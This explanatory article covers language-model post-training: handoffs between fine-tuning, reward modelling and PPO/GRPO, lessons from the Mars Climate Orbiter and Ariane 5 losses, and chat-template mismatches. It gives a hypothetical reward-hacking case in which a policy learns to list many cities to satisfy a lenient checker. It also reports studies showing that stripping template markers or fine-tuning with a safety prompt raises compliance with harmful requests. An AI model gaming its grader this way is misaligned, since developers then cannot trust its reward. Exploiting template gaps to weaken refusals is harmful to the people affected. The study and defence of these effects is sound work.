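# Failures at the handoffs between fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation

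## The stages of post-training and what passes between them

Post-training is the training that developers give a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. A pretrained model, or base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with similar questions about Germany and then Italy. After post-training, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

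The standard pattern for post-training dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example answers. A separate reward model then learns from human preferences to give any answer a numerical score. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

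These stages run as separate programs. A handoff is a point where one stage or program passes data, scores or weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) to another. The receiving program gives a meaningful result only if its input meets certain conditions, such as text having a particular format or scores being on a particular scale. If a condition isn't met, the program may stop with an error. It may also keep running with training logs that look normal, which is called a silent failure.

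### Tokens, templates and log-probabilities

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with its number, the token ID. Tokens are often parts of words. *Key Concepts*, a documentation page for Alibaba's Qwen models, shows the string " tokenization" splitting into " token" and "ization", with the leading space inside the first token. So "Paris" at the start of a line and " Paris" after a space usually have different IDs. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 tokens for ordinary text. Qwen2.5 adds 22 control tokens, also called special tokens, which mark structure, such as the start of a turn in a conversation or the end of a document.

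The chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into one string with these markers. In Qwen's format, the France prompt becomes a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the question and a marker that closes the turn. The string ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model's reply is whatever it writes next. In open software, the template is usually a snippet of code in the tokenizer's configuration file. Lambert notes that every later stage of post-training relies on the same formatting.

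The end-of-sequence (EOS) token marks the end of the reply, and the program that runs the model stops generating when this token appears. Qwen has one control token for the end of a document and another for the end of a turn. Most software for running models handles only the EOS token, so Qwen uses the end-of-turn token as its EOS token. A padding token fills up the shorter sequences in a batch so that all of them have the same length.

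At each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The log-probability of the whole answer under a model $\pi$ is then a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

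Suppose the answer is "Paris." and consists of the tokens "Paris", "." and EOS, with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. (These numbers and the scores that follow are invented.) Their product is 0.684, so the log-probability of the answer is about −0.38. Almost everything the later stages compute about an answer starts from log-probabilities like this one.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT shows the model prompts with good answers and raises the log-probability of those answers. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, the loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

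$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The fine-tuning loss sums over only the answer's tokens. A mask, a row of ones and zeros, excludes the prompt so that the model isn't trained to write the user's questions. In longer conversations, some developers count only the last reply, while others count every reply and mask the user's turns. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token is part of the answer, so the model also learns when to stop.

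InstructGPT used on the order of 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million in 2024. The stage produces a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. In the 2022 pattern, reinforcement learning starts from this checkpoint, the reward model usually does too, and a copy is kept unchanged for comparison.

### The reward model

To create training data for the reward model, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. For the France question, they might prefer "Paris." to "A city in Europe." The preferred answer is called the chosen answer, $y_c$, and the other is called the rejected answer, $y_r$.

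*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a rebuild of an early OpenAI pipeline for summarising Reddit posts. Its reward model is built in the usual way, by adding a small, randomly initialised layer that outputs one number to the SFT model. An answer's score is this layer's output at the EOS token, where the network has processed the whole text.

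The training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It treats each answer as having a hidden strength and derives the probability of a preference from the difference between the two:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model with weights $\phi$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "Paris." scores 1.2 and "A city in Europe." scores −0.3, the difference is 1.5. The model gives the annotators' choice a probability of about 0.82, for a loss of 0.20. Scores of 11.2 and 9.7 would give the same loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the preference data do not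 fix the zero point of the scale.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward

In the last stage, the model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as a loop of generation, assessment and training. The policy writes complete answers, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the rollouts, other models compute further numbers about them, and the trainer updates the policy's weights. The loop then repeats with the updated policy.

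The score is only a stand-in for what people want, so the objective also charges the policy for moving away from where it began:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

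The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}$ means the average over answers that the policy generates. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of a model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. If "Paris." has a log-probability of −0.38 under the policy and −0.88 under the reference policy, the difference is 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.05, which reduces a reward of 1.2 to 1.15.

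Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the InstructGPT pattern, turns this objective into weight updates. To measure whether an answer was better than expected, it uses one more network, the value model, which predicts at each token the reward still to come. In the simplest version, the advantage $A_t$ is the reward that followed minus that prediction. The update is meant to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

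Writing rollouts is slow, so developers often take several update steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the model that produced the batch. PPO corrects for this with a ratio of probabilities, and it limits how much the ratio can matter:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

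$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the snapshot that generated the batch. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. For example, the token "Paris" might have probability 0.50 when the policy generates it and 0.62 after two update steps, which gives a ratio of 1.24. If the advantage is positive, the objective is flat above 1.2, so the token gets no further push in this batch. If the advantage is negative, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the update pushes the probability back down. On the first step, every ratio should equal 1 because the two policies are the same.

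The value model is another large network to store and train. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\underset{i}{\text{mean}}\ \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\ \big[m_{i,t}-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

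Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, "std" is the standard deviation, and $m_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of that answer, with $A_i$ as the advantage. The objective averages over the tokens of each answer first and then over the $G$ answers. If one of four answers to the France question is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal about which answer is better.

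PPO implementations traditionally subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO includes it directly in the objective. According to Lambert, many recent runs that train models to reason omit the penalty.

### Six models that are easy to confuse

An RL run can involve six things that all look like the same language model from the outside.

| Name | What it does | Does it change during RL? |
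|---|---|---|
| Current policy | The model under training; supplies the numerator of the PPO and GRPO ratio | Yes, at every update step |
| Old policy | The snapshot from the time of the batch; supplies the denominator of the ratio | Fixed within a batch, then replaced |
| Sampler | The inference engine, with the weights loaded into it, that writes the rollouts | Yes, whenever it receives new weights |
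| Reference policy | The starting point from which the KL penalty measures drift | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores a complete answer | Frozen |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come from a partial answer (PPO only) | Yes, alongside the policy |

People most often confuse the old policy and the reference policy in conversation, since both are earlier versions of the policy and both appear in formulas next to $\pi_\theta$. Lambert calls the old policy the "reference" policy, in quotation marks, in one passage, and elsewhere adds a note to his PPO code to distinguish the two. The old policy is minutes or hours old and is used to correct for reusing a batch. The reference policy may date from before the run began, and its age determines what the KL penalty measures.

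The old policy often exists only as a list of stored log-probabilities. Some programs take these from the sampler, while others recompute them in the trainer because the sampler and trainer can assign slightly different probabilities to a token even with identical weights. Training data is off-policy if it comes from any distribution other than the current policy, so a batch becomes slightly off-policy after the first update step.

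The reward model and the value model are both language models with a layer that outputs a number, and InstructGPT's developers started the value model from the reward model's weights. Besta and colleagues explain that the reward model stays frozen to give the policy a stable target. The value model keeps training because it has to predict how well the current policy will do, which changes with every update.

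### How pipelines changed by 2025 and 2026

A grader is whatever computes the reward, and in newer pipelines the learned reward model is one of several kinds. For questions with a checkable answer, the grader can be a short program that compares the reply to the France question with the string "Paris", compares a final number in mathematics or runs unit tests on code. Training with such graders is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, which have no such answer to check, developers increasingly use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as breaking the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A language model acting as judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one number.

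Reward formulas vary considerably. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), the policy writes eight answers per prompt and GPT-5.4 Mini judges each one on every criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, minus penalties, with a minimum of zero. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines a rubric score with separate rewards for citation quality, use of search tools and output format. The format reward depends on the answer having the expected tags around its parts. The judge in *Agent-R²* (2026) receives the files that the policy produced, rather than a chat reply, along with reference files and a rubric. Grading of this sort takes a small pipeline in which one step extracts the answer, a judge reads it, and arithmetic turns the verdicts into a reward.

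Sampling and training also often run on separate processors. An inference engine such as vLLM, built to generate text fast, sends rollouts to the trainer, which sends back updated weights. In asynchronous systems, the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates, because a single answer to a hard problem can run to 100,000 tokens and waiting for the slowest one leaves hardware idle. Some rollouts therefore come from weights that the trainer has already replaced. Lambert writes that the designers presume nearly on-policy data is good enough for stable learning.

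Rollouts are longer than in the 2022 pattern, where one prompt and one answer made a complete episode. An agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a terminal or a web browser) takes many turns, and each turn is a separate call to the sampler with a longer prompt. In *T1* (2026), on training an agent for long terminal tasks, the trainer keeps the prompt's token IDs from each turn, along with the token IDs that the sampler drew and the sampler's log-probabilities for them. The trainer joins these into one long sequence and applies the reward only to the last token. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) joins two consecutive calls only if the second call's token IDs continue those of the first. Otherwise it starts a new sequence.

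The stages no longer run once in a fixed order. DeepSeek's R1 went through fine-tuning and a large RL run. Its developers then used the RL checkpoint to write and filter about 800,000 new examples, fine-tuned on those and did RL again. Since Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, several developers have trained separate specialists for different domains, then used distillation to train one final model that learns from them. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Each specialist is another checkpoint that must fit the stage that receives it.

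### The handoffs and their assumptions

The last column of this table gives the conditions that the receiving stage takes for granted.

| Handoff | What passes | What the receiver assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data to all later stages and to deployment | Tokenizer and chat template | Every stage writes the same markers, roles and spacing that the model saw in SFT |
| SFT to RL | Weights of the starting policy | The model answers in the template, ends with EOS and produces answers varied enough to earn different rewards |
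| SFT to the reward model | Starting weights | The tokenizer, template and special tokens match those of the preference data |
| SFT to the reference policy | A frozen copy of the weights | This copy is the model from which the developers want to measure drift |
| Sampler to grader | A finished rollout, as text, token IDs or files | The answer is complete, has the expected format and resembles what the grader was built to judge |
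| Reward model to trainer | One score per answer | The score comes from the EOS position, and higher means better on a stable scale |
| Checker or judge to trainer | One or more scores and their weights | Each score lies in its intended range, and the total ranks answers as the designers intended |
| Reference policy to trainer | Log-probabilities of the rollout's tokens | They refer to the same tokens in the same context as the policy's own log-probabilities |
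| Sampler to trainer | Token IDs and log-probabilities | The IDs are exactly those the sampler drew, and the trainer would give them the same probabilities under the same weights |
| One agent turn to the next | The conversation so far | Earlier tokens reappear unchanged at the start of the new prompt |
| Trainer to sampler | Updated weights | The sampler has loaded all of them, and its version is recent enough for the rollouts to count as nearly on-policy |

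## What accident investigations say about interface failures

Spaceflight engineers have lost vehicles because one program misinterpreted data from another, and they have investigated those losses in more detail than anyone has yet investigated a failed training run. Two cases from the 1990s are most relevant to training handoffs. In both, the parts involved had passed their own teams' tests, but nobody had tested them together under realistic conditions.

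### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 as a weather satellite for Mars and a radio relay for a lander due a year later. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre in California, navigated it.

The spacecraft kept its orientation with flywheels, which gradually picked up momentum from the pressure of sunlight on its lopsided solar array. It fired small thrusters to slow the wheels, and each firing also changed its path slightly. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote the result to a file, which JPL's navigation software used to adjust its estimate of the trajectory.

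According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the ground program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every firing by that factor. Suppose a firing delivered 44.5 newton-seconds (an invented figure). The file would contain the number 10, which has the right format and looks plausible, and the navigation software would read it as 10 newton-seconds. At the spacecraft's launch mass of 629 kilograms, the true change in speed would be about 7 centimetres per second, but the navigators' model would show 1.6.

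For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because of formatting errors and wrong data on the spacecraft's orientation. They worked from emails in which the contractor told them when a firing was taking place. Usable files arrived in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that they understated the effect of the firings. The size of the error was hard to measure because the navigators tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways to that line. The firings also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had dropped a plan to flip the spacecraft every day, which would have cancelled the build-up of momentum, and hadn't told the navigators.

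On 15 September the spacecraft made its last planned course correction, aiming to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. During the next week the navigators' estimate of that altitude fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it fell to 110. Engineers thought the spacecraft could survive an altitude as low as 80 kilometres. Contact ended on 23 September, 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and never resumed. Four days later the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days after that the team found the unit error. Estimates with the corrected values put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

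NASA's board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program end to end. Such a test would have followed a thruster firing of known strength from the thruster data, through the file, to the predicted trajectory. The firing's effect on the trajectory would have been 4.45 times too small. The program did have a narrower acceptance test, but testers compared its output with a hand-calculated reference that contained the same unit error, according to the developers' account that Leveson draws on in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. When the team repaired the file format after launch, it tested only whether the file could be moved to the server.

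The developers also explained where the error came from, which the board did not. Leveson and Weiss (2004), in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, report that the program came from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, whose thruster equation included the conversion to metric units. The conversion factor was buried in the equation, with no comment in the code to identify it. The new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, so the programmers replaced the equation with one from the manufacturer, and in doing so removed the conversion. Leveson also mentions a claim by the writer James Oberg that JPL never specified the units, which both the board and the developers contradict.

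### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. ESA's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an independent inquiry board, traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one as a backup, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

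One part of the reused software aligned the sensors before launch. Its results were meaningless after liftoff, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could restart without a long realignment. Launch crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it. The board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

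The alignment software calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an error. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error, because the designers had random hardware faults in mind and expected the other unit to take over. But the backup was running the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

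As the active unit failed, it transmitted a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer interpreted the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

The programmers found seven variables that could cause an overflow error and protected four of them. Protecting all seven would have used more processor time, and they had a target of keeping the workload below 80 percent. They judged that the other three, including horizontal bias, either had a physical limit or stayed far below the danger point. For horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the programmers' reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's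 specification.

The unit therefore passed its own tests, which covered environmental conditions rigorously but did not include the new flight path. Engineers also simulated many flights of the control system, using software models in place of the two reference units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified and partly because the test rig could not produce precise enough signals. ESA's board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw a definite risk in relying on the unit's separate qualification or its record on Ariane 4. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by feeding the actual trajectory to the unit's software in a simulation.

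It is debatable how much to blame the missing test. *Put it in the contract*, an analysis of the accident, treats the loss as a reuse error because nobody can test everything and a programmer who has proved a condition impossible is entitled not to check for it. Here the proof depended on the Ariane 4 trajectory, but nobody wrote that dependence into the specification of the reused part. Leveson adds that after an accident it is always easy to find a test that would have caught the error, but hard to show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. That caution applies less here than usual because the missing test was a simulated flight along the planned route.

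### Patterns that carry over to training

Leveson calls losses like these system accidents, in which the interaction between parts causes the damage. Better or additional parts may therefore not help. Both of Ariane's reference units shut down as their specification required, so the backup added no protection. Mars Climate Orbiter fits this description less well because, according to the board, one program broke a written requirement. Even so, both programs ran without crashing, and the harm arose only when the second used the first one's output.

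In both accidents, a value arrived in the expected place with an unexpected meaning. The impulse field in the orbiter's file held values in the wrong unit. Ariane's main computer received a failure report in place of orientation data. The same mistake occurs in training when a trainer adds scores from two graders as if they were on the same scale.

Reuse also played a part in both losses. The alignment software was sound for Ariane 4, and the Mars Global Surveyor program was correct until its equation changed. The Ariane 4 flights did show that the unit worked within the range of values they produced, so Leveson slightly overstates the point in writing that safe use in one environment gives no information about safety in another. But the flights were no evidence about values outside that range. A reward model is in a similar position when it scores text unlike the answers it learned from.

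Past success also became a reason to leave out checks, most clearly in the 1992 decision on the Ariane simulations. NASA's board found a widespread belief at JPL, after 30 years of successful interplanetary navigation, that "Orbiting Mars is routine". In its second report, published in 2000, the board added that the project had not identified the relevant ground software as critical to the mission, and that a rigorous definition might have led to the right level of review. A training team takes the same risk when it reuses a chat template that worked for the last model without comparing it with the text used to fine-tune the new one.

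Unlike Ariane 5, whose units failed without warning in flight, Mars Climate Orbiter showed several warning signs. The navigators saw the discrepancy in April and discussed it by email instead of filing it in JPL's formal anomaly system, which would have required somebody to resolve it. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path, but nobody had prepared the procedure and there was no time to carry it out. Leveson found much the same in the 1999 launch that left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit. An engineer at the launch site noticed before lift-off that the roll readings were wrong and left a voicemail for the software's developers, who never spoke to her directly. The closest equivalent to these warning signs at a training handoff is a PPO ratio far from 1 on the first update step.

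### Where the comparison fails

NASA's board could tell which program was at fault because a document specified the units. A training run usually has no such document. Its conditions are scattered across configuration files, default settings and the memory of the people who wrote the code, so two programs can be incompatible, for instance over which one supplies the old policy's log-probabilities, without either breaking a rule. NASA's board recommended auditing all data passed between the two teams on the lander project for compliance with the specification, but most training pipelines have no specification to audit against. ESA's board recommended identifying every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives, then checking the range those values can take. That advice applies better to training pipelines. Even where a written specification exists, it can leave out something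 essential, as the Ariane 5 specification did with the rocket's trajectory.

Training faults also tend to make a model worse by degrees, whereas both spacecraft were lost outright. The contrast is weaker for Mars Climate Orbiter, whose error accumulated over nine months, but its loss was unmistakable once it went below its minimum safe altitude, and an inquiry followed within weeks. A language model still answers questions when it has learned somewhat less than it could have, so its developers may release it without suspecting a fault, and a two-point drop on a benchmark does not lead to a formal inquiry. But developers, unlike the investigators, can repeat a run with a single handoff repaired and compare the two models, if they have the computing time.

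The most fundamental difference is that training responds to its own faults. The factor in the orbiter's file was 4.45 in both April and September, regardless of what the spacecraft did. In reinforcement learning, a constant factor like this might have no effect. If every reward in a GRPO run were 4.45 times too large, dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the factor.

Other errors grow during training. Suppose a checker gives full reward to any reply that contains the name of the right capital. On a hard question, the policy writes three honest wrong answers and one reply that lists a dozen cities, including the right one. Only the list earns a reward, so the update makes such lists more likely. A flaw that affected one answer in a hundred at the start may affect most of them by the end. The developers would see the average reward rise, without a warning like the two conflicting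 sets of figures that Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had.

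## Chat templates from fine-tuning to deployment

The SFT program, the reinforcement learning sampler, the reward model and the deployed product all apply a chat template. They often run separate template code, or the same code with different settings, and their output strings can differ by a single character. The reward model's scores depend on its input having the format it was trained on.

### One conversation in two templates

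Qwen's template follows ChatML, an early attempt by OpenAI to standardise message formats. Zephyr, a family of open chat models, uses a different template. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter shows the same conversation in both. This table does the same for the question about France, assuming that both templates use one tokenizer, which encodes each marker as a single token. The last column shows which tokens count towards the fine-tuning loss.

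| Part of the string | ChatML | Zephyr | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the question | opening marker, "user", line break | user marker, line break | No |
| Question | "What", " is", " the", " capital", " of", " France", "?" | the same seven tokens | No |
| End of the question | closing marker, line break | EOS token, line break | No |
| Start of the reply | opening marker, "assistant", line break | assistant marker, line break | No |
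| Reply | "Paris", "." | the same two tokens | Yes |
| End of the reply | closing marker | EOS token | Yes |

ChatML puts 15 tokens before the answer and Zephyr puts 13. Only three tokens count towards the loss in either case, but the model predicts them from all the preceding tokens, so what it learns also depends on the template's markers.

### How a template can differ between stages

Developers usually write chat templates in Jinja, a small language for filling in text. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert warns that minor issues in a template, or a mismatch with the tokenizer, can break training. The ChatML code in the RLHF Book stops with an error if user and assistant turns don't alternate, but it doesn't check for any of the faults below.

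If a developer fine-tunes a model in ChatML but the sampler uses Zephyr's role markers, the model receives markers it never saw in fine-tuning, and a tokenizer with no entry for them splits them into ordinary pieces of text. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar mismatch by removing parts of the template from prompts to released models. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 17.7 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, with its full template and 48.8 percent without the role markers. The rate rose from 12.2 to 22.3 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and from 11.6 to 17.8 percent for Gemma-2-2B. Qwen and Gemma complied less often when given the bare request without any markers (32.1 and 14.5 percent) than with the partial template, but Llama complied most often with the bare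 request (35.7 percent).

Whitespace is easier to overlook. The ChatML code trims the spaces around each message, but a hand-written renderer may not. A space normally shares a token with the word after it, so a prompt that ends in a stray space makes the model continue from a lone space token, which it has rarely seen before a word. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models for coding agents, describes a related problem at the end of the prompt in a competitor's base model, which has no chat template. When Poolside tested the Gemma 4 base model on code completion, it had to add two spaces to the end of the prompt because scores in three programming languages dropped significantly without them.

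Some models expect a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of every input. The ChatML code writes this token, and many tokenizers also add one when they convert a string to token IDs. If a program uses both, the model receives two in a row, though it may have been fine-tuned with only one. Logs that hide special tokens show the same text in both cases, so a developer has to look at the IDs to find the difference.

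A marker that is the same in every stage can also cause problems if the model hasn't learned what it means. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and a token that never appears in the training data keeps roughly the embedding it started with. Poolside reserved markers for turns, reasoning and tool calls before pretraining, gave them random embeddings and first used them in post-training. This was manageable in the smaller model, XS.2, but in M.1, which has 226 billion parameters, the mismatch with ordinary embeddings caused spikes in the gradients, "dead experts" (parts of the network that had stopped contributing) and wider instability. To remedy this, Poolside set each marker's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces that spell it, then trained only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps. Of the approaches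 it tried, this gave the most stable training and the fewest badly formatted tool calls at the start.

If the loss mask is off by a few tokens, the model receives the right text but is trained to produce the wrong part of it. For example, a mask built by counting positions in the Zephyr string has 13 zeros and then three ones. When the same mask is applied to the ChatML string, the loss covers "assistant", the line break and "Paris". The model is then trained to produce a header that the template already supplies, but not the full stop or the closing marker, so it may not learn to stop. The logged training loss can even be lower than usual, because the header is the same in every example and the model soon predicts it perfectly. A mask that starts too late leaves out the first token of the answer, which often determines whether the model helps or refuses.

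The last difference is a system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's first message, that is present in only one stage. This can happen by accident. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the tokenizer of MPT-7B-8K-Chat, an older chat model, inserts a default system prompt if the calling program supplies none. The paper also reports a case in which the difference helped.

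### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 Meta model, with five different templates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested each resulting model with all five templates. Two templates were plain text, one using a simple question-and-answer layout and the other the instruction layout of the Alpaca dataset. Two more wrapped these layouts in Llama 2's chat markers. The fifth added Meta's recommended safety prompt to the simple chat version.

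Helpfulness was measured as accuracy on GSM8K. For safety, GPT-4 rated the model's answers to 400 direct harmful requests on a five-point scale. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating, averaged over three runs.

| Template in fine-tuning | Accuracy, same template at test | Harmful, same template at test | Accuracy, safety prompt at test | Harmful, safety prompt at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
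| Plain, simple | 33.0 | 40.1 | 23.8 | 0.4 |
| Plain, Alpaca | 34.0 | 57.5 | 24.0 | 0.1 |
| Chat, simple | 33.4 | 11.0 | 30.0 | 1.1 |
| Chat, Alpaca | 33.1 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 1.0 |
| Chat with safety prompt | 33.5 | 18.1 | 33.5 | 18.1 |

The standard advice to match the templates was right for accuracy, since every model did best at mathematics with the template it was tuned on. Some mismatches were worse than no fine-tuning. The model tuned on the plain Alpaca layout scored 6.1 percent with the simple plain layout, while the original model scored 15.3 percent with that same layout.

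Using the same safety prompt for fine-tuning and testing, however, made the model less safe. With the prompt, the original model gave no answers with the worst rating, but after fine-tuning with it, 18.1 percent of answers were rated harmful. When the researchers added the prompt only at test time, an approach they named "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", the figure was 1.1 percent and accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Neither stopping training early nor fine-tuning with one safety prompt and testing with another achieved as good a trade-off.

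The result carried over to other models to different degrees. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 27.0 to 4.5 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. For Mistral 7B, it reduced them from 48.0 to 19.0 percent, still far above the original model's 4.5 percent.

Lyu and colleagues write that the mechanism is not well understood. In their results, the model fine-tuned with the safety prompt gave harmful answers 18.1 percent of the time when tested with the prompt and 6.8 percent without it. In the original model, the prompt had reduced harmful answers from 2.8 percent to zero, so fine-tuning reversed its effect. A plausible explanation is that every training example paired the safety prompt with a helpful solution rather than a refusal, so the prompt became a cue to comply.

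On that reading, the standard advice still holds for markers and layout. The simple chat template uses the same markers with or without the safety prompt, and it lost the least accuracy of the four mismatched rows. A system prompt is an instruction, and fine-tuning can change how the model responds to it.

### Tests on newer models

Budathoki and colleagues tested a larger mismatch on models from 2024. They trained on 15,000 general instructions, either with the full chat template or with none, and always tested with it. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 17.8 percent of HarmBench requests when trained without the template, about the same as before training, and 31.9 percent when trained with it. For Gemma-2-2B, training without the template was safer than training with it on one benchmark (28.7 against 53.2 percent) but less safe on HarmBench (20.4 against 13.3 percent).

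The models trained without the template also learned less. Qwen's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.5 to only 23.9 without the template, compared with 29.2 with it, so the model may have stayed safe partly because it changed so little. Runs that mixed the two formats are better evidence that the template itself matters. These runs used distillation, in which a small model also learns to match a larger model's token probabilities. With half the examples in each format, Llama-3.2-3B kept nearly all the gain in answer quality (28.6 against 29.0) but complied with 23.1 percent of HarmBench requests instead of 39.8 percent.

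Fine-tuning on GSM8K itself weakens refusals less in most newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on five harmless datasets. GSM8K left refusals largely intact in all but OLMo-2-13B, where compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points. However, they trained much more lightly than Lyu and colleagues, using 1,600 examples rather than six passes through the dataset, so newer models are not necessarily more robust. The Alpaca instructions weakened refusals in every dense model they tried.

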